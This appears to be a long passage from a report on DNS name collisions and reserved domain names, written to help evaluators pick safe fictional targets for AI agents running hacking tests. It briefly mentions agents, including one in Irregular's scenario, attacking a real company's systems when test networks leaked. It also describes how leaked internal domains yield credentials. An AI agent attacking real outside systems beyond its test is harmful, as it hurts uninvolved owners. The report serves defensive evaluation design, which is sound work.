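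The researchers looked for three patterns that reveal a computer's suffix. Two were automatic lookups for names beginning with "wpad" or "isatap" (a way to find certain IPv6 routers). The third came from the Chrome browser, which used to test each network by looking up three random names with the suffix attached. Together these patterns revealed 2,762 private suffixes in 498 of the 885 TLDs. Most of these TLDs had only a few, but .office had 264 and .ads had 247. The TLDs with the most suffixes also tended to attract the most complaints, so the measurements reflect real problems to some extent.

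ICANN received 47 collision reports, 34 of which concerned TLDs that had gone through controlled interruption. The researchers rated seven of these as severe and ten as significant. One report came from an organisation with 30,000 employees in more than seven countries, and another concerned 1,400 servers in 800 schools. A third of the reports from organisations mentioned remote staff or virtual private networks. A remote computer can use the office resolver only while such a network connects it to the office.

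JAS's final report in 2015 took a favourable view of controlled interruption and described the public response as "annoyed but understanding and generally positive" (quoted in Murphy, 2015, *It's official*). By then ICANN had received fewer than 30 reports of disruptive collisions, and none met its threshold for emergency action, a clear and present danger to human life. A company could lose its whole network for a day without meeting that threshold.

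The evidence on whether people understood the warning is mixed. ICANN's researchers searched the web for 127.0.53.53 and found 17 cases of disruption, and 13 of the discussions linked the address to ICANN. But the search could find only people who had noticed the address. In a separate survey, a minority of affected respondents had found the address or thought it helpful. ICANN concluded that controlled interruption is effective at disrupting systems but not at identifying the cause.

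It is also unclear how many people fixed their systems. In captures from four root-server identities, queries for the private suffixes fell from 62.3 million in 2014 to 21.4 million in 2015 and 3.6 million in 2021. The sharpest fall came just after controlled interruption began, and before query minimisation was common. That timing is consistent with the warnings having worked, but delegation alone would also reduce the count. Once a TLD is delegated, resolvers cache its name servers and send later queries straight to them, so the root servers receive fewer queries even if nobody has changed a setting.

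The warnings didn't reach everyone before the names had public owners. A fifth of the private suffixes had ordinary addresses in the public DNS at some point after the interruption, and in 2021 the root servers were still receiving queries for 336 of those suffixes. Some of those queries may have come from legitimate users of the new public names. The researchers found no public "wpad" or "isatap" records under any of the suffixes.

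### Testing a TLD before awarding it

Controlled interruption happened too late to inform the decision to award a TLD. ICANN also could not use it to learn what the affected software was trying to do, because the connection attempts stayed on the user's machine. ICANN therefore compared it with three alternatives in Study Two, the 2024 report that contains both root-cause analyses. All four methods require ICANN to temporarily delegate the TLD to servers that record queries for it.

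| Method | Answer to a query | Effect on the user | What the servers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | The name exists but has no address | Probably none | DNS queries |
| Controlled interruption | 127.0.53.53 | Applications fail | DNS queries |
| Visible interruption | A public server that rejects connections | Applications fail | DNS queries and connection attempts |
| Visible interruption with notification | A public server that explains the problem to web browsers | Applications fail, but some users see an explanation | DNS queries and connection attempts |

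More informative methods expose more private data. With notification, a browser might send details of an internal web request to the public server before receiving the explanation. The server wouldn't store those details, but they would still cross the internet. ICANN had used only controlled interruption, so it had no data on how well the two visible methods would warn people.

Another limitation of controlled interruption is that it works only with IPv4, because the newer IPv6 has no exact equivalent of the 127 range. JAS considered this acceptable in 2015, when few systems used IPv6 alone. A later document on ICANN's community site objected that JAS had measured resolvers rather than the laptops and other end-user devices most likely to have collisions. By the time of Study Two, just over 40% of Google's users had IPv6 connectivity, although most of them could presumably still use IPv4.

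Study Two proposed a new risk assessment before ICANN awards a TLD. A technical review team first checks existing data and can recommend adding a high-risk string to a list of names that ICANN won't delegate. If the string passes, ICANN delegates it temporarily so that the team can collect live queries. This produces better data than a root capture because the TLD's own servers receive only relevant queries and can limit caching of each answer to 60 seconds. Delegation also makes resolvers that minimise queries send more of each name. The team then advises the Board, and ICANN can withdraw the delegation quickly if something important breaks. A string can come off the list if an applicant offers an acceptable plan to reduce the risk. Study Two recommended putting .corp, .home and .mail through the same process.

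ICANN's Board approved the new framework, which still includes controlled interruption, in September 2024 for the round of new TLDs planned for 2026. A forum summary, *Name collision*, describes a consultation ICANN held in late 2025 on extending controlled interruption to IPv6, before deciding how to run it in the 2026 round.

### What carries over to fictional targets

None of these programmes would have protected the company that agents attacked in Irregular's scenario. They cover private names whose TLD is new or doesn't exist yet, but the company owned an ordinary domain. Queries for such a domain get normal answers, so they aren't among the failed lookups that researchers count. Controlled interruption wouldn't have helped either, because ICANN applies it to new TLDs, not to new registrations under existing ones.

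An evaluator can't use the query totals to estimate how likely an invented name is to have an owner, because a fictional company's name could be missing from every root capture and still belong to a real business.

The router case is a much closer match because someone typed a plausible placeholder under an existing TLD, apparently without checking who could own the names beneath it. Between 2012 and 2016, wpad.domain.name had an owner but almost never had an address, so someone who only looked up its address would probably have concluded that the name was free. Evaluators should therefore check whether a domain is registered as well as whether it resolves. They should also check what a website does from more than one location, since only six of ICANN's 56 test locations received the proxy instructions.

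Like a laptop taken off a company network, a machine that an evaluator copies from the test network to another network may stop using the resolver that holds the private records, and the same name can then get a public answer. ICANN similarly warns that giving a company's resolver authority over its private suffixes is "not a panacea".

Search lists can cause a collision even when every fictional name is safe. Suppose an evaluator builds the agent's machine from an office template whose search list still contains the suffix example.com. When the agent types "db", meaning the fictional database, the machine adds the suffix and looks up db.example.com. If the test network can reach the office resolver, the agent may get the address of the evaluator's real database.

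In three of the 17 cases from ICANN's web search, people had chosen a name because they expected it not to resolve. An evaluator who invents a domain makes the same assumption. The software in the 17 cases included a unit test, a small automated check that programmers run on their code. Its author, like the others, got an unexpected answer when the public DNS changed.

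## What has happened when internal names leaked and someone else owned them?

To learn what a computer would send to a stranger who answered its leaked query, someone has to own the name and run a server on it, because counts of leaked queries don't show this. A domain investor and several security researchers have done so and published what their servers received.

### corp.com

Mike O'Connor registered corp.com in 1994 and kept it for 26 years. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a news site about computer crime, traced the domain's strange traffic to the "corp" setting that administrators had copied from Microsoft into their Active Directory networks. Outside the office, a Windows feature called name devolution, which fills out short names, led many laptops from these networks to look for "corp" resources at corp.com.

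Early on, O'Connor briefly ran a mail server on the domain and received unreleased financial filings and personnel reports. He wrote back to some of the companies, but most didn't know what to do, so he switched the server off.

In 2019, Schmidt of JAS persuaded the domain's owner to put off a sale so that JAS could study the traffic. Over eight months, more than 375,000 Windows PCs tried to send information to the domain that was meant for internal networks. Their requests included attempts to log in and to open shared files. JAS then briefly ran a server that imitated a Windows login. So many credentials arrived that JAS stopped after 15 minutes and destroyed the data. A similar test with email received over 12 million messages in about an hour. Most were automated, but some were sensitive, and JAS destroyed those too. Schmidt estimated that the domain would give its owner an immediate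 foothold in about 30 of the world's largest companies.

Some network operators doubted the danger. In *Re*, a reply on a network security mailing list, Kristoff (2020) reported that resolvers serving thousands of computers had logged no corp.com queries that day. He acknowledged that this might be anecdotal and that his organisation wasn't a corporation. His observation is compatible with Schmidt's, because the traffic came from companies that had kept one particular setting, and most other networks would have seen little of it.

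Microsoft had released updates that reduced the problem, but few affected companies installed them. To do so, a company had to take down its whole Active Directory network at once, and the updates could slow or break other software. O'Connor, who had once turned down $20,000 from Microsoft, put the domain up for sale in February 2020 at $1.7 million. Microsoft bought it that April for an undisclosed sum. The laptops still sent traffic to the domain after the sale, but Microsoft now received it. As KrebsOnSecurity pointed out, any company whose internal network uses another domain it doesn't control remains exposed.

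### Company networks on domains nobody had bought

A company that built its network in 2005 could reasonably have chosen an internal domain ending in .llc, because that top-level domain did not exist. It opened in 2018, and anyone could then register the company's internal domain. Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, exploited this in a test that an IT services firm had hired him to run. *Internal Domain Name Collision 2.0* (Caturegli, 2025) describes how the firm's mail server disclosed an internal domain under .llc. Once Seralys controlled that domain on the public internet, an employee's laptop at home looked up its proxy settings there and sent a username and a hashed password, which is a scrambled form that an attacker can test guesses against. In the anonymised example on Caturegli's slides, a guessing program found the password within three seconds.

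Caturegli then searched for other companies in the same position. Many internal machines issue their own security certificates, which often contain the machine's private name. By August 2024 he had found more than 9,000 domains in such certificates under TLDs that might appeal to businesses, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). About 20% of those under .ad, .cloud and .group had no registered owner. In his 2025 slides, the share for .ad alone was much higher, at 2,484 of 2,795 names. The two searches probably covered different sets of names, so the figures don't show that the problem grew.

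The .ad ending belongs to Andorra, but it also suggests Active Directory to Windows administrators. One certificate in use contained the name memrtcc.ad, short for Memphis Real-Time Crime Center. Andorra's registry required a matching trademark, so Caturegli paid $160 for the domain and $500 for the trademark registration. As soon as he set up a DNS server, hundreds of Windows computers began trying to log in, each sending a username and a hashed password. The usernames belonged to Memphis police officers, and he concluded the computers were laptops in police cars. When he added a mail record, he also received automated messages from the department's IT help desk.

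He first reported this to the city on April 2, 2024. He also tried the US Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the journalist Brian Krebs before the city's information security manager contacted him on August 13. The city confirmed the leak and began arranging to take over the domain.

Other administrators seem to have heard that internal names should end in .local, which is reserved for local networks, but put "local" first and built their networks on local.ad. Caturegli registered local.ad to keep it from anyone else, and found that its private users included the City of Newcastle in the UK and a European mobile phone company. He counts more than 1,200 private domains that collide with local.ad or internal.ad. He also holds wpad.ad, which could supply proxy settings to strangers' computers and received over 140,000 requests in one week, according to DomainTools' *Breaking Badness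 Cybersecurity Podcast*.

Software can repeat this mistake many times. In *Lost in the .cloud*, Caturegli (2025) reports that over 140 certificates from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, contained the same unregistered .cloud domain. He bought it for $3.98 and within a few days logged more than 390,000 queries from internal machines trying to find one another. IBM replied promptly, took over the domain before the end of May 2024 and fixed its own systems.

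That August, a second scan found 634 addresses exposing another 135 unregistered .cloud domains. These names combined a machine's name with a customer's account name, and the ones Caturegli registered belonged to IBM's customers. He suspects IBM's setup software generated them without checking whether anyone could register them. IBM said it had fixed the cause and notified the customers, but he was still receiving queries in May 2025. An evaluator who generates fictional companies with a script could produce unsafe names in the same way.

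In 2025, Caturegli recorded web requests for two .ad domains that matched internal names at Absorb Software, which makes training software. In 24 hours, his server received login credentials, access tokens and requests from tools that download software packages. An attacker could have answered the package requests with malicious code. Caturegli reported the leak by email, on social media and through the company's contact form. The sales department replied to the form in six minutes, but his slides record no response from the security team.

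### Router names and developers' names

Owners of Fritz!Box routers, made by the German company AVM, type the local name fritz.box into a browser to reach the settings page. The router answers that lookup itself, but a phone or laptop that uses an outside resolver gets the public DNS answer instead. That answer was an error until someone could register the name.

The .box TLD opened to the public on January 18, 2024. Four days later, someone registered fritz.box, wpad.box and o2.box, and put fritz.box up for sale at about $1 million. The price fell to roughly $250,000 within a week. AVM filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that handles domain name disputes, and on April 12 the agency decided to transfer the domain to AVM. AVM could rely on an established brand, but an evaluator who has just invented a company has no comparable claim to its name.

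Zyxel, another router maker, was slower to accept that it had the same problem. When Caturegli reported traffic to zyxel.box and sphairon.box, Zyxel first replied that most of the traffic was probably unrelated to its routers, because the queries came from all over the world and Zyxel had deployed those models only in parts of Europe. After he sent more evidence, Zyxel agreed that its customers' devices could leak these names if they used an outside resolver, and planned to register both domains.

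The .dev domain caused problems before the public could register names under it. Programmers had long used .dev names for copies of websites that ran on their own computers. Google acquired the top-level domain, which entered the root zone in 2014. In December 2017, Google's Chrome browser began requiring encrypted connections for every .dev name. Local sites without a certificate stopped loading, although their names still resolved to the programmer's own machine. Google opened registration to the public in 2019, which added the risk that a stranger would own a name programmers were using locally.

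ICANN's own warning system, controlled interruption, also left a name that outsiders could register. It points a new TLD's mail records to a host called "your-dns-needs-immediate-attention" under that TLD. The .kids TLD still had these records when names under it could be registered, so the security group Cisco Talos registered the host's name. Cisco Talos' *What's in a name* reports that outside systems then tried to relay email through the group's server. The operator of .kids removed the records after Talos contacted it.

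### Certificates for names without an owner

Encryption should limit what a stranger can do with a leaked connection, because the server has to present a certificate for the name the user requested. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers trust them to check that each applicant controls the domain. For years they also issued certificates for internal names. These names had no public owner to check, so several unrelated companies could hold valid certificates for the same name.

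ICANN's *NCAP Study 1 Report* (2020) lists these certificates among the early concerns about new TLDs. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee had described the danger in SAC057, a March 2013 advisory. An attacker could buy a certificate for a name under a proposed TLD, wait for the TLD to go live, and then impersonate the name's public owner. The committee obtained such a certificate, which showed that the attack was practical.

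The CA/Browser Forum, the body of certificate authorities and browser makers that sets the industry's rules, had already planned to phase these certificates out. From July 2012, its rules barred authorities from issuing any internal-name certificate that would expire after November 1, 2015, and required them to revoke all remaining ones by October 1, 2016. Many new TLDs would go live before those dates, so in February 2013, after a private warning from ICANN, the forum added a faster rule. Once ICANN published a contract for a new TLD, authorities had 30 days to stop issuing certificates for names under it to people who didn't control those names, and 120 days to revoke the certificates such people already held.

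The ban stops private users of a name from impersonating its public owner, but it doesn't protect those users when their traffic leaks. Caturegli owned the two domains that matched Absorb's internal names, so he obtained valid certificates for them. Certificates can also mislead an agent. A fictional company's site may produce a certificate warning while the site of a real company with the same name loads normally, which can make the real site look more authentic.

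### example.com and a Japanese company's mail servers

Nobody can register example.com, yet for years Microsoft's software connected it to a real company. Ars Technica's *Odd anomaly caused Microsoft's network to mishandle example.com traffic* (2026) reported the fault in January. It was discovered in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, which can automatically fill in the server settings for a new account.

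*Microsoft mishandling example.com*, a first-hand account on a technology site, reports that when its author set up a dummy account for email@example.com, Outlook chose two mail servers under sei.co.jp, a domain owned by the Japanese manufacturer Sumitomo Electric. The same settings appeared on Windows and macOS, on different networks and with different DNS resolvers. No DNS record for example.com pointed to those servers. The author says the fault began no later than February 2020.

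The lookup went wrong before it reached the DNS:

1. Outlook sent the email address to a Microsoft service called Autodiscover.
2. The service returned the names of two servers under sei.co.jp, one for incoming mail and one for outgoing.
3. Outlook could look up those names in the public DNS, which correctly returned Sumitomo Electric's addresses.
4. Outlook could then try to log in there with the test account's username and password.

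Ars Technica confirmed the second step by querying Microsoft's service and publishing the response, which marked both servers as not validated. Example.com remained reserved throughout, but reserving a domain has no effect on the settings a software company keeps for its own service.

It is less clear how the Japanese servers got into those settings. Microsoft initially gave no explanation, even after the routing had stopped, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic*. The first-hand account describes the exposure of test credentials as a possibility, not as an observed event at the Japanese end. The harm was probably small, since test accounts tend to have dummy passwords. But an agent setting up a mailbox for a fictional employee could have followed the same four steps if its test network allowed connections to Microsoft.

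### Why the leaks lasted

Some of these names were safe when people chose them. Nobody could register a domain under .llc, .box or .dev until those TLDs existed, and the people who used them privately had no reason to check again. Other names were unsafe from the start. O'Connor already owned corp.com when Microsoft released Windows 2000, and .ad was a working country code long before Caturegli found police laptops using it. Checking each name when it was chosen would have caught the ones that were already unsafe, but only repeated checks could have caught those that became unsafe later.

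The organisations whose internal names leaked had little chance of noticing. Connections to internal servers worked in the office, failures elsewhere looked like the normal result of being away, and the evidence was in a stranger's logs. JAS found signs that some corp.com queries came from Microsoft's own networks. Caturegli's slides include a misspelled name server, akam.ne, that went unnoticed in a Mastercard DNS record for years. CISA's *WPAD Name Collision Vulnerability*, a US government alert, warns that a work computer may in some cases be vulnerable even in the office.

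The leaks also continue where nobody has bought the matching domain. At a 2025 conference in Melbourne, Cisco recorded DNS traffic from attendees' Windows laptops and found queries for the servers that manage logins at the attendees' employers. Anyone who runs a public wireless network can see similar queries.

The new owner of a name can collect credentials without breaking into anything, just by running a server that responds to login attempts, as JAS did for 15 minutes. Hashed passwords take some work to recover, but weak ones take very little. Query logs alone reveal machine names and often the company behind them. Caturegli spent $7,538 on 148 domains, about $51 each, and recorded more than 3.3 billion DNS requests over 12 months.

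Most of the people in the published cases disclosed what they had found, and several gave the domains back. The problem is probably worse than these cases make it look. A criminal who bought an internal domain and used the passwords would have good reason to keep quiet, so we can't tell from the published cases how often this happens.

### When the traffic is an attack

In these cases, the organisation whose names leaked was at risk, and an honest owner of the name removed most of that risk. Thousands of companies were safer because O'Connor left corp.com idle. In an agent evaluation, the owner is also a target, so the owner's honesty does not give the same protection.

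Agents also respond differently when a login fails. A police laptop sends the same login request to whatever server answers and gets no further if it is rejected, while an agent, such as Claude Opus 4.7 in Irregular's scenario, reads the response and tries something else. The danger of corp.com came from hundreds of thousands of computers, but one persistent agent can seriously damage a domain that gets no other stray traffic.

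A domain owner who receives leaked logins can often work out where they come from. Caturegli identified the Memphis police as the source by searching for the usernames. An agent's attack looks much like other attacks on public websites, so unless the evaluator includes something to identify it, the owner may never learn that it was a test or whom to tell.

An agent that reaches the wrong server can also leak secrets, as other misdirected software can. It may try passwords from the scenario or upload files from the test network. It may also install whatever package the server offers. If any of those passwords also work on the evaluator's real systems, the server's owner can use them there.

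Microsoft's remedy for corp.com was to buy the domain, and evaluators can do the same. If an evaluator owns the public version of a fictional company's domain, misdirected attacks and leaked credentials reach a server the evaluator controls rather than someone else's. The protection ends if the evaluator lets the registration lapse.

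## Which domain names can never belong to anyone else?

Two organisations have set aside domain names that nobody can register. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards as a numbered series called RFCs, has reserved names for tests, examples and systems that work differently from the DNS. ICANN, which decides what enters the root zone, has reserved .internal for private networks. An evaluator can't pick from these names at random, because one of them leads to a real web server and several don't work as ordinary host names.

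### Names for tests and examples

*Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) set aside four top-level domains: .test for testing DNS software, .example for documentation, .invalid for names that are obviously wrong, and .localhost for a computer's own address. It also listed example.com, example.net and example.org, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the keeper of the internet's central registries, already held for use as examples.

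Their reasons apply closely to agent evaluations. A site might run tests on a nonexistent TLD that later goes live. Or a programmer might use a live TLD, believing the code will only ever run on an isolated network, and the code then runs outside it. Irregular's scenario went wrong in much the same way 27 years later.

The 1999 document didn't tell software how to treat these names. *Special-Use Domain Names* (Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013), also known as RFC 6761, added those rules. The document points out that ICANN can keep a name out of the root zone but has no authority over private DNS servers, which could still return an address to a program that relies on the name never resolving. Only a rule in the protocol itself covers every network, so RFC 6761 gives each name separate rules for users, application writers, resolver developers, server operators and others. Registries must refuse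 to register any of the names in the normal way.

The rules for .test suit a test network best. Applications treat db.payroll.test like any other name and pass it to the resolver. By default the resolver should return an error without querying any outside server, but its operator can configure it to give private answers. The name then works inside the test network, but the lookup fails if the agent's query reaches another resolver that follows the rules.

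Applications treat .example names the same way, but resolvers should look them up normally. A leaked query for db.payroll.example may therefore reach a root server, but the agent gets an error instead of an address.

Software should reject .invalid names at once, and Cheshire and Krochmal don't allow operators to override this. A .invalid name therefore won't work for a machine the agent has to reach, but it suits one the agent shouldn't reach, such as a retired backup server that an old email in the scenario mentions. Names under .localhost always refer to the computer that looks them up, so an agent told to attack db.localhost would attack its own machine.

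Most of the resolver rules use "SHOULD", which in IETF standards leaves room for exceptions, and some software has not followed them. Wijngaards (2015), in *rfc6761 compliance*, quotes users who noticed that Unbound, a common resolver, didn't seem to treat .test and .invalid specially. According to an undated bug report to ISC, which maintains the BIND name server, BIND's default list of locally answered zones also appeared to lack both names. Current versions may behave differently. An evaluator can check by looking up a random name under .test and watching whether the resolver contacts another server. If it does, the root will still return an error, so the lookup leaks the name but doesn't lead to a connection to a stranger's machine.

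The protection depends on where the reserved word appears. Any name ending in .test is safe, but "test" directly before .com is an ordinary domain that someone owns. The same is true of "example" under most other endings, or when a hyphen joins it to another word. Administrators who built their networks on local.ad made this kind of mistake with .local.

### Names for other systems

The IETF reserved .local in 2013 for multicast DNS, described in RFC 6762. With this protocol, a computer looking up printer.local sends the query to every device on its local network instead of to a resolver, and the device with that name answers. If an evaluator puts db.local in a private zone, some machines will never query that zone. Worse, if the test network shares a local segment with office equipment, a real device could answer. An agent that has broken into one machine could also answer queries from neighbouring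 machines and impersonate the target. That might be a legitimate attack in some scenarios, but the evaluator should include it deliberately.

The IETF reserved home.arpa for home networks in RFC 8375 in 2018. It works with ordinary DNS software, and resolvers should answer for it locally unless their operator configures something else. It is safe for a scenario set in someone's house but would look odd in one set at a company.

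Two other endings, .onion and .alt, are reserved for systems outside the DNS. Tor, the anonymity network, uses .onion for hidden services, and RFC 7686 requires ordinary resolvers to return an error for such names. A machine with Tor installed can still reach real .onion services, and one of the agents in AISI's incident used Tor. RFC 9476 reserves .alt for other naming systems that don't use the DNS protocol. Nobody can register a .alt name in the public DNS, but someone may use the same name in another system. Neither ending is therefore a good choice for a test server.

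### How ICANN chose .internal

None of the IETF's names was meant for a general private network, such as a company's. In September 2020 SAC113, an advisory from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, recommended reserving one TLD for such networks and never delegating it. Sinha (2024), who chaired ICANN's Board, later restated the committee's four criteria for the name: it had to be a valid DNS label, not already be in the root zone, not be confusingly similar to an existing TLD, and be relatively short, memorable and meaningful.

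ICANN first asked the IETF's leaders whether it had the authority to reserve a top-level domain for private use. They raised no objection and said the IETF would not reserve the same name for a technical use. IANA then assessed the candidates and picked .internal over .private in January 2024, as Murphy (2024) reports in *It's official, .internal is blocked forever*.

The public comments were mostly about length and matters ICANN had ruled out of scope. ICANN's *Proposed Top-Level Domain String for Private Use* (2024) reports 32 responses, of which 13 supported the choice, including those from Amazon and Google. Six wanted something shorter, and one said the word was not meaningful enough. Eight asked for additional names, but the Board had authorised only one. Three suggested designating .local, which ICANN turned down because that name is already used for multicast DNS.

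On July 29, 2024, ICANN's Board permanently reserved .internal from delegation. ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024) records a concern from the community that the reservation might change nothing, because nobody can make equipment vendors or network operators use the name. The reservation does little for existing networks, since a company whose machines have names under .corp still has the same problem until it renames them. But an evaluator building a new scenario can use .internal immediately.

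In their letter, the IETF's leaders expected ICANN to record .internal in a list of reserved domains, not in the special-use registry that RFC 6761 created. Resolver developers therefore have no protocol rule to follow for .internal. Unless someone configures a resolver to answer for .internal, it will send a query for db.payroll.internal towards the root like any other query.

### How the names compare

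| Name | Purpose | Reserved by | What a resolver should do | Use for a fictional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .test | Testing | IETF, 1999 | Return an error, unless set up to answer privately | Good |
| .example | Documentation | IETF, 1999 | Look it up normally; the root returns an error | Good |
| example.com, .net and .org | Documentation | IANA; listed by the IETF in 1999 | Look it up normally; public answers exist | Only in text, or with no route out |
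| .invalid | Names that must fail | IETF, 1999 | Return an error | Only for dead links |
| .localhost | The computer itself | IETF, 1999 | Return the computer's own address | Unsuitable |
| .local | Multicast DNS | IETF, 2013 | Return an error; devices use multicast instead | Poor |
| home.arpa | Home networks | IETF, 2018 | Answer locally by default | Good for a home |
| .alt | Naming systems outside the DNS | IETF, 2023 | Nothing special | Poor |
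| .onion | Tor services | IETF, 2015 | Return an error | Unsuitable |
| .internal | Private networks | ICANN, 2024 | No special rule; the root returns an error | Good, especially for internal hosts |

These ratings cover only whether a name is safe and whether it works. An evaluator might also hesitate to use a reserved name because an agent may recognise it and suspect a test.

### Reserved names that still lead somewhere

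Nobody can register example.com, but it resolves to a public address. Cheshire and Krochmal note that IANA runs a web server there, with a page that explains what the domain is for. If a scenario uses www.example.com as its target and the test network leaks, the agent's attack on the fictional company will reach IANA's server. A deeper name such as db.example.com is less likely to resolve publicly, but an agent that gets an error there may well try the parent domain next.

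Software settings can also link example.com to a real company, as those in Microsoft's mail service did. Names ending in .test or .example are safer for live machines because the public DNS has no addresses for them.

Even then, the agent's resolver has to pass on the error. Some internet providers' resolvers instead return the address of an advertising server. An agent that looked up db.payroll.test through such a resolver could receive that address and start attacking the server.

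The evaluator's cloud provider can also resolve names under .internal. Amazon and Google give their cloud customers' machines .internal names, and at Google one such name leads to the service that provides a machine's access credentials. If a test network in one of these clouds forwards lookups it can't answer to the provider's resolver, an agent that guesses .internal names may find parts of the evaluator's real setup.

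Nobody has exclusive use of a .internal name. *A Top-level Domain for Private Use* (Davies, McConachie and Kumari, 2026), an internet draft, gives the example of accounting.internal, which many networks might use for different machines. If two such networks are later joined, the names collide. A browser that moves between them may send one network's cookies to the other's server. An evaluator who runs several test networks should therefore keep them apart or give each one its own subdomain, such as range1.internal.

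Public certificate authorities aren't expected to issue certificates for .internal, .test or .example names. If the fictional company's websites need to be encrypted without causing certificate warnings, the evaluator has to create a private certificate authority and make the agent's machine trust it.

### Why some resolvers reject private answers

DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the DNS, lets name servers sign their answers so that resolvers can detect forgeries. Each zone authenticates the keys of the zones below it, starting at the root. A validating resolver stores the root's public key, its trust anchor, and checks the chain of signatures from there. Some parts of the DNS aren't signed. A parent zone can indicate this with an insecure delegation, which delegates a domain without authenticating a key for it. Resolvers then accept unsigned answers from that domain.

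The root contains no delegation for .internal, secure or insecure. Suppose a validating resolver forwards queries for .internal to the evaluator's private name server:

1. The agent's machine looks up db.payroll.internal.
2. The resolver forwards the query, and the private server returns 192.0.2.25 without a signature.
3. The resolver checks with the root whether .internal may be unsigned.
4. The root returns a signed statement showing that no such TLD exists.
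5. The resolver concludes that the private answer is a forgery and returns an error.

Names under .test and .example have the same problem, because the root's signed statements show that those TLDs don't exist either. The IETF avoided it for home.arpa by adding an insecure delegation in the public DNS that points to servers with no private data.

The failure doesn't directly expose an outsider, because the agent gets an error instead of someone else's address. But it can make the target unreachable, and two of Anthropic's four incidents began when an agent lost its target. An evaluator should therefore test lookups from the agent's own machine before a run. An evaluator who controls every resolver can easily fix the failure by exempting the private suffix from validation or having the resolver hold the private zone itself. The fix is harder on an ordinary company network, where laptops and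 applications may do their own validation.

That difficulty led some IETF participants to ask for an insecure delegation of .internal as well, which they debated in April 2025 on the mailing list of the IETF's DNS operations group. Andrew McConachie of ICANN, who co-wrote the draft, said the Board's resolution clearly reserved the name from delegation, without distinguishing secure from insecure, and that the IETF could not change that. Peter, a participant from the DNS provider deSEC, replied that ICANN's glossary defines delegation as assigning authority over a domain to a registry operator. He thought an insecure delegation that assigned no such authority would be compatible with the Board's purpose, and suggested asking the Board what it had meant.

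McConachie's reading is closer to the wording of the resolution, though Peter had a point about its purpose, since the name was reserved for private use, which validation interferes with. The IETF had also discussed whether to make .internal a special-use name under RFC 6761, without reaching clear agreement. The May 2026 version of the draft keeps the position that .internal has no delegation and lists the validation failure among the consequences that users should consider.

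That version, the sixth revision, had been submitted for publication as an informational document outside the IETF's consensus process and was awaiting its authors' response to a review. It was due to expire on November 7, 2026, because internet drafts last at most six months unless renewed. The reservation rests on the Board's resolution, so it doesn't depend on the draft.

### Why an invented TLD is no substitute

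Using .test is safer than making up an ending, such as the fictional company's name, because nothing guarantees that a made-up ending will stay unused. Both options take the same work, since the evaluator has to run a private zone either way.

ICANN is currently processing the largest batch of applications for new top-level domains (TLDs) since 2012. It accepted applications from April 30 to August 12, 2026, and 1,606 were going forward on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *ICANN Sets March 16 Deadline for 2026 Domain Application Comments* (2026). Of these, 705 compete with at least one other application for the same or a similar name. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports that none had entered the root zone by then and that ICANN had not yet set dates for several of the remaining steps. Many applications will fail or be withdrawn, but the 1,930 applications in the 2012 round had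 produced 1,241 live TLDs by June 2026.

Evaluators might use several of the proposed names as private suffixes. When ICANN published the applications in October, 13 applicants wanted .agent, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and .api and .hub had ten applicants each. 101domain, a domain registrar, lists .core, .portal and .internet among the more than 300 applications from one company, Link Freedom Group. ICANN's public list, *Applications*, also includes .account and .accounting. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* describes a general shift in this round towards names for AI agents and developer infrastructure, which are also the sort of names people give to machines in a test.

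A scenario built on one of these endings would work normally today, but if an evaluator reused it in two years to compare a new model with an old one, the same names might resolve to someone's servers.

ICANN's collision assessment is unlikely to detect this, because an isolated test network leaks no queries for it to find. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't rely on the Name Collision Observatory, which ICANN launched to show applicants whether a name is at high risk. A low-risk result also makes it easier for someone to obtain the TLD, whereas an evaluator wants nobody to obtain it.

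The endings .home, .corp and .mail are not permanently safe. Galvin's *Name Collisions* describes them as suspended indefinitely, which is weaker protection than the permanent reservation of .internal.

### A domain the evaluator owns

The other sound choice is a name under a domain the evaluator has registered. If example.net stands for that domain, the fictional database can be db.payroll.example.net. Nobody else can register a name under that domain, so the database's name is unique across the internet, unlike any reserved name.

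The May 2026 version of the draft on .internal recommends an owned subdomain for private networks "in almost all cases", with .internal as a possible option for isolated networks that will never connect to the internet. The first version, by Davies and McConachie (2024), presented the two as equal alternatives and gave no advice on when to choose which.

A test network can seem to fit that exception without being isolated, as happened in Anthropic's incidents, where everyone involved believed the networks were isolated. Where a leaked lookup ends matters more to an evaluator. A lookup for a .internal name ends in an error at the DNS root, while one for an owned domain reaches the evaluator's public name servers, and the result depends on what the evaluator has put there.

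The domain's public DNS zone should contain no addresses for the scenario's machines, and preferably no addresses at all. Many registrars point a newly bought domain at their own advertising page until the buyer changes the settings. An agent that looked up the fictional company's website through a public resolver before then would get the address of the registrar's server.

A wildcard record poses a similar danger. Within its zone, it supplies an answer for every name that has no record of its own. If the evaluator has a wildcard that points to the company's real website, a leaked query for hr.payroll.example.net returns that website's address, even though nobody created a public record for "hr". Without the wildcard, the lookup fails.

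The scenario should also have a separate domain from the one the evaluator uses for business. An agent that can't get into db.payroll.example.net may try example.net next, and it should not find the evaluator's staff portal or mail server there. A domain with a previous owner can bring unwanted traffic, as corp.com did on a huge scale, so it is better to choose one that nobody has registered before.

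An evaluator who registers a domain has to keep it for as long as any copy of the scenario exists, including copies that customers or other researchers hold. Automatic renewal helps, but it fails if the payment card expires or the employee who opened the account leaves. Cheshire and Krochmal print the registration record for example.com, which shows locks against deletion, transfer and changes. Many registrars offer similar locks to ordinary customers.

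If the public example.net zone is signed with DNSSEC and has no entry for "payroll", a validating resolver will reject unsigned private answers for that name, as it does for .internal. But here the evaluator controls the parent zone, and can leave it unsigned or add the insecure delegation that the root lacks for .internal.

Owning the domain also helps the evaluator detect leaks, if it can see the query logs of the domain's public name servers. No legitimate user should look up the scenario's machines in the public DNS, so a single query for db.payroll.example.net suggests that a test network has leaked. A leaked query for a .test or .internal name may reach only a resolver or root server that someone else runs, and the evaluator would probably never hear about it.

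## Which IP addresses are safe to give a fictional target?

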